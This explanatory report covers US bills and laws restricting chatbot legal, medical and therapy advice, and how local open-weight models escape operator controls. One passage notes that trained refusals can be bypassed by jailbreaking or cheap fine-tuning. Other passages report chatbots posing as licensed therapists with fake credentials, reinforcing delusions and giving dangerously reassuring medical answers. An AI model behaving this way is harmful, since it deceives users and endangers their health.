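# Restricting AI expert advice and banning open-weight models run at home: the proposals, the arguments and enforcement

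## Hosted models, local models and where a rule can apply

Two kinds of proposed law would limit what the public can get from artificial intelligence. One kind would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally only a licensed professional may give, such as a diagnosis or an opinion on a lawsuit. The other would stop people from publishing, hosting or running AI models that anyone can download. Most of the proposals are American, and most date from 2025 and 2026. For both kinds, who a rule can bind depends largely on whose computer runs the model.

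### Weights

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a program built around a language model, which consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and a computer repeatedly adjusts each number slightly until the model becomes good at predicting what comes next. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) likens the weights to dials that shape the output. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights into memory, combines them with numbers that represent the user's words, and calculates the response one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough memory can do this without asking the developer.

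An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. "Open source" normally means more than this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so recipients can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Terms of use also vary. Alibaba's newest small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, carries the standard Apache 2.0 license, which lets people modify it and use it commercially (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Other developers write their own licenses, with limits on commercial use or on training a competing model.

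### Who controls the conversation

The weights of a hosted model stay on a company's servers. Users send questions and receive answers over the internet, so the company that offers the chatbot (its operator) receives every question and can keep a record of it. The operator can also refuse requests, either by training the model to refuse, which changes its weights, or by using filters, separate programs that check the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. The operator can change how the model behaves for every user at once by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions or replacing it with another model. It can also switch the model off.

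A local model runs on the user's own machine. The user downloads the weights once, opens them in a free program such as llama.cpp or Ollama, and can then use the model offline. Nobody else sees the conversation, though a local model with a web-search tool does send its search queries over the internet. The law firm Cooley stresses this privacy in *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies, because a hosted model requires them to send their data to a third party. Cooley is equally clear that whoever runs a local model becomes responsible for monitoring, security and safeguards against improper content.

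The operator's filters do not come with a downloaded model, so a person running one at home decides whether to add any. The refusals trained into the weights do come with it, and a freshly installed local model will still turn down some requests. But those refusals are weak once the user has the weights. Özcan and colleagues describe two ways around them: jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the safeguards fail, and fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that changes the weights at little cost. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

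The developer also cannot take back a local model. Open-weight models "come with no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary*. The developer can publish a better version or delete the original page, but copies people have already downloaded keep working unchanged.

An open-weight model can be hosted as well as run locally, and treating "open-weight" and "local" as synonyms could cause a good deal of legal confusion. A company can download an open-weight model, put it on its own servers and sell access to it. Cooley calls such firms managed inference providers. The provider can log and filter use of its hosted model and switch off access, much as OpenAI can, but it has no control over other copies. Some developers release the weights of some models and withhold those of others. In November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and did not release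 the weights. Stan (2026) notes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that this was a break with earlier Qwen flagships. A few weeks later Alibaba made the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B available for anyone to download.

### What fits on a home computer

Whether a person can run a model alone is mainly a matter of memory, and the arithmetic is short. A computer stores each weight in some number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so:

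memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Published models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, shrinks the file. According to Google's documentation for its open-weight Gemma 4 models, lower precision uses less memory and power but sacrifices some capability.

A model with 30 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 16 bits per parameter, more than any ordinary graphics card has. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, it needs 15 GB, which fits on a strong consumer card with 24 GB. A model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB at 4 bits, or twenty-one such cards, so in practice it runs on a server in a company or a data center.

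Current open-weight models fall on both sides of that divide. The table below lists the sizes their developers publish, and the last column shows the result of applying the rule.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 15 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | 15.5 GB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 17.5 GB |
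| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | about 490 GB |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB |

The two large models came out in the second half of 2026, and Raschka (2026) gives their sizes in *Blog and Notes*, a running log of new releases. Google says on Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* page that the 31-billion-parameter model is meant for consumer graphics cards and workstations.

Real 4-bit files are larger than the rule predicts, partly because the people who compress them keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a firm that makes tools for running models locally, lists 4-bit versions at 20.5 to 24.7 GB, where the rule predicts 17.5 GB. This model also has an 11.5 GB lookup table that the "35B" in its name leaves out. The table can be kept in ordinary memory or on disk. *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here*, by a hobbyist at InsiderLLM,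 reports that the rest of the model then fitted on a 24 GB card and produced about 127 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads. A 12 GB card produced 34. The model is this fast because it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token (the "A3B" in its name), though the computer has to store all of them. A law that set its limit by parameter count would have to specify whether a table like this one counts.

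A model needs working memory in addition to the memory for its weights. It stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far, so this memory grows with the text. According to the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, the weights of an older Google model with 27 billion parameters take 16.2 GB at 4 bits. A 24 GB card can hold these weights plus a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, which adds 1.4 GB, but not one of 32,000 tokens, which adds 11.2 GB. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B* gives 17 to 20 GB for the 4-bit weights and 37 to 40 GB in total with a conversation of the maximum length.

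Newer designs need less memory for each conversation. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* reports that Meta's model stores only 52 kibibytes per token, so even its longest conversation, about 131,000 tokens, should add no more than 7 GB. The memory limit already matters little for the uses discussed here, because a question about a rash or a lease runs to a few hundred words. Someone who wants to load an entire medical record or court file will reach the limit sooner.

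A person with a good gaming computer can run a capable model on their own, though it will be weaker than the strongest hosted models. To run a trillion-parameter model, they would need to rent or buy a server.

### The parties a rule can bind

Six parties are involved between the training of a model and a person reading its answer. In the table below, a model hub is a website from which people download weights. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues.

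| Party | Hosted model with private weights | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and often operates it too | Trains the model and publishes the weights; has no hold on the copies |
| Model hub | Absent | Supplies the download, then drops out |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the servers, unless the operator owns them | Absent, unless the user rents a server |
| Chatbot operator | Runs the model and deals with the user | Absent |
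| Device maker | Supplies a phone or laptop that only displays the text | Supplies the chip that does the computing |
| User | Asks the questions | Asks the questions, runs the model and can alter it |

Hosted and local models differ most in when a rule can apply. The operator of a hosted model is involved in every exchange, so a rule on the operator can take effect at any time. The developer and the hub of a local model are involved only until the download, so a rule imposed on them after that can affect only future copies. The developer still has the license, but it gives little control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

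Some companies fit more than one row of the table. Amazon trained Ergo, rents out cloud servers and designs chips. It optimized Ergo for those chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). A business that downloads Ergo and puts it behind a chat window on its own website becomes an operator when the first customer types something. The table also leaves some people out. A home user of Qwen4 will often download a compressed copy that Unsloth made, rather than Alibaba's original file, and run it in a program that a separate group of volunteers wrote. A statute that names only "the developer" does not make clear whether it means Alibaba, Unsloth or the volunteers.

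Having no operator affects compensation as well as control. Cooley warns companies that self-hosted models may come without the indemnity many hosted services offer, which is a promise by the provider to cover certain losses, including those from harmful or inaccurate output. A person running a model at home is in a similar position. Someone who gets ruinous advice from a hosted chatbot at least has a company to sue, but if the advice came from a downloaded model, the possible defendants are the developer that gave the file away and the person who ran it.

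### Licensed professions

In the United States, professional licensing is mostly a state matter, usually justified on the grounds that clients cannot judge the work for themselves. Someone with chest pain cannot tell a sound diagnosis from a confident guess, sometimes not even afterwards, and a professional's mistake can kill someone or lose them their house. States therefore let people practice medicine or law only after they have completed the required schooling and passed an examination, and can take the license away from those who do the work badly or dishonestly. Doing the work without a license is called unauthorized practice, and it is often a crime even if the advice was right. But the work is hard to define. Anybody may write a book that explains how wills operate, because that is general information, while telling a particular widow what to put in her will looks much more like practicing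 law. States draw the line in different places, and a chatbot can cross it within a single conversation by explaining wills in general and then drafting one for the person who asked.

A chatbot cannot hold or lose a license, so a legislature that wants to extend the licensing rule to chatbots has to make a person or company responsible for what they produce. New York's bill S7263, for example, would make the "proprietor", meaning the operator, responsible.

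That choice is workable for hosted models, because the operator can be found and can change what the model does. But if a tenant asks Gemma, running on a graphics card at home, whether an eviction notice is valid, the tenant is both the user and the nearest thing there is to an operator. Unauthorized-practice law is of little use here, since it generally leaves people free to handle their own affairs, such as representing themselves in court or deciding what to do about a fever. A tenant who began advising the neighbors for a fee would fall under that law, with or without a computer. Even a strict rule on operators does not reach a person who runs the model alone. To reach that person, a legislature would have to act against the user directly or regulate the device maker, the model hub or the developer who published the weights, and the law would then be regulating open-weight models rather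 than advice.

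## Laws and bills that restrict AI advice

A legislature that wants to keep chatbots out of a licensed profession can ban them from posing as professionals or ban the advice itself, whatever the chatbot claims to be. Licensing law already applies both kinds of ban to people. In New York, section 6512 of the Education Law makes it a crime to practice medicine without a license, and section 6513 makes it a separate crime to use the title of physician without one. ChatGPT does not normally introduce itself as a doctor, so a ban on posing would leave nearly all of its medical answers unaffected, while a ban on advice could remove most of them. New York's S7263 started as a ban on advice and became a ban on posing, but its title stayed the same.

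### New York's S7263

State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in April 2025. The original wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), puts the duty on a chatbot's "proprietor", defined as any person, business, institution or government body that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot used to interact with users. The definition excludes developers that only license their technology to a proprietor. OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT, because it runs ChatGPT itself. If a hospital licensed OpenAI's model for a chat window on its own website, the hospital would be the proprietor, and the bill would not make OpenAI liable for what patients read there. *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that one company may supply the model, another fine-tune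 it and a third offer it to users, and that several of them could be proprietors at once.

The proprietor must not let the chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" or take any action that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. For law, the bill refers to the part of the Judiciary Law that bars anyone but an admitted attorney from practicing. For the other professions, it refers to sections 6512 and 6513 and identifies those professions only by article number. The thirteen articles cover medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, engineering, architecture, psychology, social work and mental health counseling, but not accountancy.

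To apply the test, a court would ask whether an unlicensed person who typed the same answer would have committed an offense. The bill therefore depends on the unclear line between general information and personal advice. In 1967, New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions, because it did not advise any particular reader. A chatbot's reply to one person's problem looks more like a consultation than a book. Perkins Coie expected the bill's effect to depend on how courts read "substantive" and "practice", and thought proprietors might respond by filtering or abandoning their health and legal chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) shows that the earliest Assembly version, from March 2025, also barred "any medical or psychological advice", whether or not giving it would be a crime.

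Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and a proprietor that willfully broke the law would also pay the winner's costs and attorney's fees. There was no minimum award, so someone who got a wrong answer that caused no harm would have recovered nothing. The right to sue belonged to "a person", not just "a user", so a landlord who had to defend a hopeless case brought by a tenant using a chatbot might also have tried to sue the proprietor.

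Under the bill, a proprietor cannot disclaim liability "merely" by telling users that the chatbot is not human. The bill also requires every chatbot to carry a conspicuous notice that it is an AI program, so if that notice were a defense, any company that posted it would avoid the bill's restrictions on advice. The word "merely" leaves some doubt about whether a fuller warning, such as one telling users to see a lawyer before acting, would protect the proprietor.

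The bill's supporters gave two different accounts of its purpose. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, quotes the stated aim of ensuring that "professional advice is provided only by human professionals". But Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, wrote that users could still get general information and advice, as long as the chatbot did not present it as coming from a licensed professional. The bill's text at that time had no such exception. The main criticism in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* was that the bill was framed as a measure against impersonation but imposed liability where nobody had falsely claimed a license.

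### The rewrite and the end of the session

On May 26, 2026, the New York State Senate printed an amended S7263 that matched Gonzalez's description much better. The new version calls the proprietor an "operator" and drops the ban on substantive advice. Instead, it would bar an operator from knowingly permitting its chatbot to impersonate "an actual or fictitious practitioner" of a covered profession in a way that would be a crime, or unlawful practice of law, if a person did it. It covers the same professions and still excludes developers that license their technology.

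The amendment also replaced private lawsuits with enforcement by the attorney general, who could seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The amended text presumes that an operator knows a chatbot cannot lawfully practice a profession, but the attorney general would still have to show that the operator knowingly let the impersonation happen. An operator would have a defense if a user deliberately got around its terms or safeguards. This would cover a company whose chatbot plays a doctor only after an elaborate trick. It would be less useful to a platform that lets anyone publish a "psychiatrist" character, because the people who then talk to that character have not bypassed any terms or safeguards.

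The bill did not pass in the 2026 session. StateScoop reported that it cleared its committee 6–0 earlier in the year, but the bill tracker LegiScan's page *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5 and records no floor vote. The same thing had happened in June 2025. The Assembly's matching bill reached the list for a final vote. On June 5, 2026, lawmakers also finished passing a different bill, which strictly limits chatbots that talk to minors about mental health, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

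Gonzalez introduced another bill, S10675, on August 5. It keeps the impersonation rule and adds teachers to the covered professions (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It went to the Rules Committee too. Descriptions of S7263 as a ban on legal and medical advice were fair until May 2026 but are now out of date.

### State laws on AI therapy

Therapy is the only field in which states have enacted bans, and the count depends on how "ban" is defined. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), a November article in Becker's Hospital Review, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website, identifies six states with laws aimed at AI therapy but says only Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont prohibit it.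 The other two are Tennessee and Utah. Tennessee's one-sentence law bars advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional but does not restrict AI therapy itself. Utah permits mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, and bars companies from selling what users type. Moen left out any law that could not be read on an official source, which may explain why Colorado and Maine are missing.

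Illinois wrote the strictest legislative model, and Rhode Island copied its structure almost word for word, according to Moen. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy offered or advertised to the public, and expressly applies this rule to therapy by "Internet-based artificial intelligence". It defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes this definition very broad. Read alone, the definition could cover a chatbot that helps someone sleep better after a breakup.

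Exemptions narrow the Illinois law further by excluding religious counseling, peer support (help from people who have been through similar troubles themselves), and publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer" therapy. A general chatbot's best defense would be that it is self-help material. Whether a conversation counts as "materials" is an open question, but if it does, the law's reach depends mostly on how a company presents its product. The law clearly forbids an app sold as an AI therapist, but it probably does not forbid ChatGPT from consoling the same user.

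Illinois also restricts how licensed therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it works from recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make independent decisions or "detect emotions or mental states".

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) contains both types of rule. Its rule on posing forbids an AI provider to state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, or that the system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. Its rule on the service forbids making available a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. That wording seems to cover a model built to treat depression, but not a general model that happens to answer a question about it. Self-help products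 are exempt here too, as long as they do not purport to offer professional care.

Nevada defines a provider more broadly than New York's bills, which were written for whoever runs the chatbot. Nevada's statute covers anyone who "operates or provides" an AI system and has no exception for developers. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to act as a therapist and posts the weights for download may well have made a forbidden system available under Nevada law. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a Nevadan downloads a general model and talks to it about grief, because nobody has offered that person a system programmed for therapy.

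### California's SB 903

California nearly joined these states. SB 903 passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but California's Legislature rarely overrides vetoes.

California's SB 903 was narrower than its author's press release suggested. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, announced that the bill would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), forbids companies to advertise or "otherwise purport to offer" psychotherapy delivered by a companion chatbot, including by claiming that the chatbot is a therapist. Ibarra (2026), in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, described the bill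 more accurately as a ban on advertising chatbots as therapy plus rules for AI in formal health settings.

Those rules made up most of the bill. A clinic could not let AI diagnose, make treatment decisions or judge how urgently someone needed care unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. AI could hold therapeutic conversations with patients without that review only if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the tool for that purpose and the tool met federal privacy rules. The bill defined psychotherapy only as diagnosing or treating a disorder, leaving out the word "improve" from Illinois's definition. A general chatbot that made no claim to be a therapist could have kept discussing anxiety with Californians much as before.

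The table sets the main American measures side by side.

| Measure | Status | What it restricts | Maximum penalty | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S7263, first text | Replaced in May 2026 | Advice that would be unlicensed practice | Actual damages, plus costs and fees if willful | Yes |
| New York S7263, amended | No floor vote | Posing as a licensed professional | $15,000 a day | No |
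| Illinois | In force since August 2025 | Therapy without a licensed professional | $10,000 per violation | No |
| Nevada | In force since July 2025 | Posing as a therapist or doctor; systems built to give therapy | $15,000 per violation | No |
| Tennessee | In force since July 2026 | Advertising AI as a mental health professional | $5,000 per violation | Yes, through consumer law |
| Utah | In force since May 2025 | Undisclosed AI; sale of users' data | $2,500 per violation | No |
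| California SB 903 | Vetoed in September 2026 | Advertising companion chatbots as psychotherapy; clinics' use of AI | Set by licensing boards' existing powers | No |

Moen also counts twelve laws in eleven states on "companion" chatbots, which are built for friendship or romance. The laws require the operator to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They do not otherwise restrict the chatbot's advice.

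### Lawsuits under existing licensing law

A state may not need a new statute to restrict AI advice. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to invented characters, under the state's existing medical licensing law. The state alleged that one character had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a false license number. That claim is easy for a licensing regulator to challenge, because a person who did the same would be breaking the law even before giving any advice. It is harder to decide whether a company "holds itself out" as a doctor when a user designed the character, on a site where users know the characters are fictional.

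In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practiced law in Illinois without a license. According to the insurer, ChatGPT encouraged a woman to reopen a disability claim that she had already settled, and it drafted filings for her. The complaint is about the legal work, so it does not depend on anyone having mistaken ChatGPT for an attorney. Unauthorized-practice rules exist mainly to protect clients from bad advisers, but here the user's opponent was relying on them to recover what the filings had cost it.

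### The limits companies set themselves

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Earlier versions had a similar rule. ChatGPT kept answering health and legal questions, though some news reports took the policy to mean it would stop. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, publicly denied the reports and said the model's behavior had not changed. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, where users can connect their medical records and ask about them, though OpenAI says it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

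OpenAI's usage policy sets rules for customers, which helps explain why ChatGPT still answers legal questions. A start-up that used OpenAI's model to sell personalized legal opinions with no lawyer involved would break the policy and could lose its access. But a tenant who asks ChatGPT about a lease is not providing advice to anyone, and OpenAI did not set ChatGPT to refuse such questions. The policy would have done little to protect OpenAI under the first version of S7263, because the duty in that version was to stop the chatbot from giving the advice.

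Not every model run at home comes with terms of this kind. The Apache license on Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B has no clause about licensed professions, so someone who runs that model locally has not agreed to any limit on advice.

### Two rules from Europe

Under European Union rules, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease, and it must then meet safety requirements before sale. A symptom checker marketed for diagnosis is covered, but a company that disclaims any medical purpose for its general chatbot has a good argument that the chatbot is not, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it. The EU rules therefore give more weight to a company's description of its product than New York's first text gave to a disclaimer.

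Germany comes closer to regulating the advice. Its Legal Services Act restricts, with some exceptions, any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that this did not cover Smartlaw, a website that assembled contracts from a customer's answers to set questions. The court reasoned that the software worked through typical situations its makers had anticipated and did not examine the customer's actual case. A language model has no fixed list of situations and responds to whatever facts the user types, so the court's reasoning does not obviously extend to it.

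### Two questions under three sets of rules

The table shows how widely these rules differ on two ordinary questions. A New York tenant types "my landlord kept my deposit", and someone else types "I have had chest pain for an hour". A chatbot could answer each with general information, a judgment about the person's own case, or a judgment in the voice of a professional. The table applies both versions of S7263 to those answers as if each had become law, and Nevada's statute as if the users lived there. No court has applied any of the three to answers like these, so the entries are interpretations of the text.

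| The chatbot's answer | S7263, first text | S7263, amended | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New York landlords have 14 days after you move out to return a deposit or itemize deductions." | Probably allowed, as general information | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Yours missed the deadline, so you are owed all of it. Here is your court claim." | Probably barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| "As your attorney, I advise you to sue." | Barred | Barred, if the operator knowingly permits it | Allowed; the law covers only mental health care |
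| "Chest pain that lasts this long can be a heart attack. Call 911 now." | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "That sounds like heartburn. Take an antacid and wait." | Barred, as diagnosis and treatment | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I'm a doctor, and you can safely wait." | Barred | Barred, if the operator knowingly permits it | Possibly barred, if the company knowingly caused the claim |

The last Nevada entry results from an oddity in the statute's wording. The list of forbidden titles includes "doctor" and is not expressly limited to conversations about mental health, although a court might well read that limit into it.

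The heartburn answer is the most dangerous of the six, and the amended New York bill would permit it as long as the chatbot did not claim to be a doctor. The bill's original text would have barred that answer, but it would also have barred the tenant's court claim, which might be correct. In Illinois, a chatbot that told the user the chest pain was a panic attack and led them through a breathing exercise would arguably be diagnosing and treating a mental health problem. The company would have to argue that its chatbot was only self-help material.

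## The arguments over reserving expert advice to licensed people

People who want to reserve expert advice for licensed people worry about wrong answers, such as one that mistakes a heart attack for heartburn, while their opponents worry about losing correct ones, such as the tenant's court claim. Both sides can accept that chatbots produce both kinds of answer, but they disagree about how much good advice is worth losing to prevent the bad. In City & State New York's *Don’t let AI chatbots pretend to be doctors and lawyers* (2026), Gonzalez wrote that chatbots can be very helpful, and that people often use them because professionals are expensive or overbooked.

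### The case for restriction

Gonzalez argues that because a person who poses as a doctor commits a crime, a company whose chatbot does the same should be held responsible. *New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots* (El-Yaouti, 2026) quotes a Reuters interview in which Gonzalez complained that no law stopped a language model from claiming to be a lawyer or therapist and advising people on that basis. This argument applies only to chatbots that pose as professionals. To justify restricting the advice itself, supporters need reasons that would apply even if the chatbot made clear it was a chatbot, and the professional bodies offer several.

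One argument for reserving expert advice to licensed people is accountability. The fact sheet for California's SB 903, reproduced in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), argues that AI "does not carry the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional". A therapist who harms a client can lose their license and career, which gives them a personal reason to be careful with every client, while nobody at OpenAI faces that threat over a single conversation.

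One reply is that an injured user can sue the company, and a court order against a company can change the product for every user at once. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026), Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT described his dizziness and blood pressure swings as "not something dangerous". He put off treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a blood clot in the lungs. Besides damages, he is asking the court to withdraw the model and to halt OpenAI's new health feature until independent auditors find it safe, which would be roughly equivalent to suspending a license. But licensing also screens people before they see their first client, and ChatGPT did not have to pass an outside examination before it answered Winters.

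A professional also owes the client care and confidentiality. Lawyers generally cannot reveal what a client tells them, even to a court. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that attorney–client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude. The health research organization KFF (2026) found that 41% of Americans who had used AI for health had given it personal medical information, such as test results, although 77% of the public worried about the privacy of such data. The concern about confidentiality, which hardly applies to local models, is a good argument for privacy rules but a weaker one for restricting advice, because a legislature could make chatbot conversations confidential without restricting the advice.

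The usual justification for licensing, that clients cannot judge the work, carries over easily to chatbots. In June 2026, 95% of the people who used chatbots for health told pollsters that the information was at least somewhat helpful, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. These users can tell whether an answer was clear, but most cannot tell whether it was right, and a mistaken but reassuring answer may well get a high rating. Defenders of access can point out that many users get a second opinion. KFF found that 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, though only 42% of those who asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional.

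Psychologists are most worried about people in crisis. In February 2025 Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association (APA), warned the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists. He was concerned that these products reinforce a user's thinking where a therapist would challenge it (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). He cited a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI character that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Wright (2025) told Congress on behalf of the APA that one "psychologist" character on the same site had been used in more than 4.9 million chats.

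The profession's own survey is more mixed. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 97% of psychologists think chatbots may reinforce harmful behavior or delusions, and that 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. But among psychologists whose patients regularly talked with chatbots, 41% said the patients used them to reinforce healthy coping skills. Only about 6% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply. The survey also provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot but have no psychologist.

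A ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals would cover the Character.AI cases but not the case that opens Gonzalez's article. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly coached him, and nothing in her account suggests that ChatGPT claimed a license. Rules on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users would address that danger more directly than a licensing rule, without affecting the tenant's court claim.

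### The case for access

The access argument is that many people would get no professional help if they couldn't use a chatbot. It is strongest in civil law, where Americans generally have no right to a free lawyer. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, low-income Americans get inadequate help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. The corporation, which Congress set up to fund legal aid, reports that its grantees turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million a year. Only 29% of the people they do help get full representation, and the rest get advice or brief service.

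These figures come from an organization asking Congress for more money. The 92% is from its survey for *The Justice Gap* (2022), which measured how much help people lacked before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot show whether chatbots have since supplied any. Still, the figure would remain high after any plausible correction. A supporter of restriction could reply that the state should pay for lawyers instead. According to the budget request, serving every eligible applicant would cost $2.1 billion a year, compared with $979 million to keep serving half. Even the larger sum would not help people who never apply or who earn slightly too much to qualify.

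Pew found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health. In January 2026 OpenAI said that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). By July the company's figure was over 300 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026).

But most of these people could probably see a doctor. In KFF's poll, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of care as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. About a third of adults had used AI this way, so those who cited cost were roughly 6% of all adults. Pew found that upper-income adults were more likely to use chatbots for health than lower-income adults (48% against 28%), the opposite of what one would expect if people turned to them mainly for lack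 of care. Cost matters more to poorer users, though. Raynes and Maese's Gallup report, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, found that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

The popular statistic that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours deserves less weight than it gets. It comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which defines clinic hours as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., only three-eighths of the day. If people asked evenly around the clock, 63% of conversations would fall outside those hours, or 73% if weekends count as closed. The figure therefore does not show that people save their questions for the night, though a parent with a feverish child at 2 a.m. does have few other places to ask.

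The two arguments conflict over mental health. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults asked AI about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, while insurance made no difference for physical health. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla for the bill to restrict AI therapy. The states' bans therefore cover the field with the best evidence of unmet medical need, which may also be the field where users find it hardest to recognize a bad answer.

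Access to AI advice is worth having only if the advice is better than none. Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past month because of what AI told them. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, but it also says that a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that group would be closer to 9 million. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary, and skipping them saved time and money. Others may have been like the one Winters put off, and a poll cannot show which were which.

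### Who gains from a license

Licensing also protects the incomes of license holders. Oliver Roberts, the law professor who criticized S7263 in Bloomberg Government, warned that it could be "a windfall for lawyers" because it would suppress cheaper sources of information. Roberts runs an AI company, so he may also have a financial interest. The sponsors of SB 903 included California's associations of psychologists and of family therapists, whose members compete with AI therapy for clients. However, the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association opposed the bill's April version, which would have limited how providers themselves use AI.

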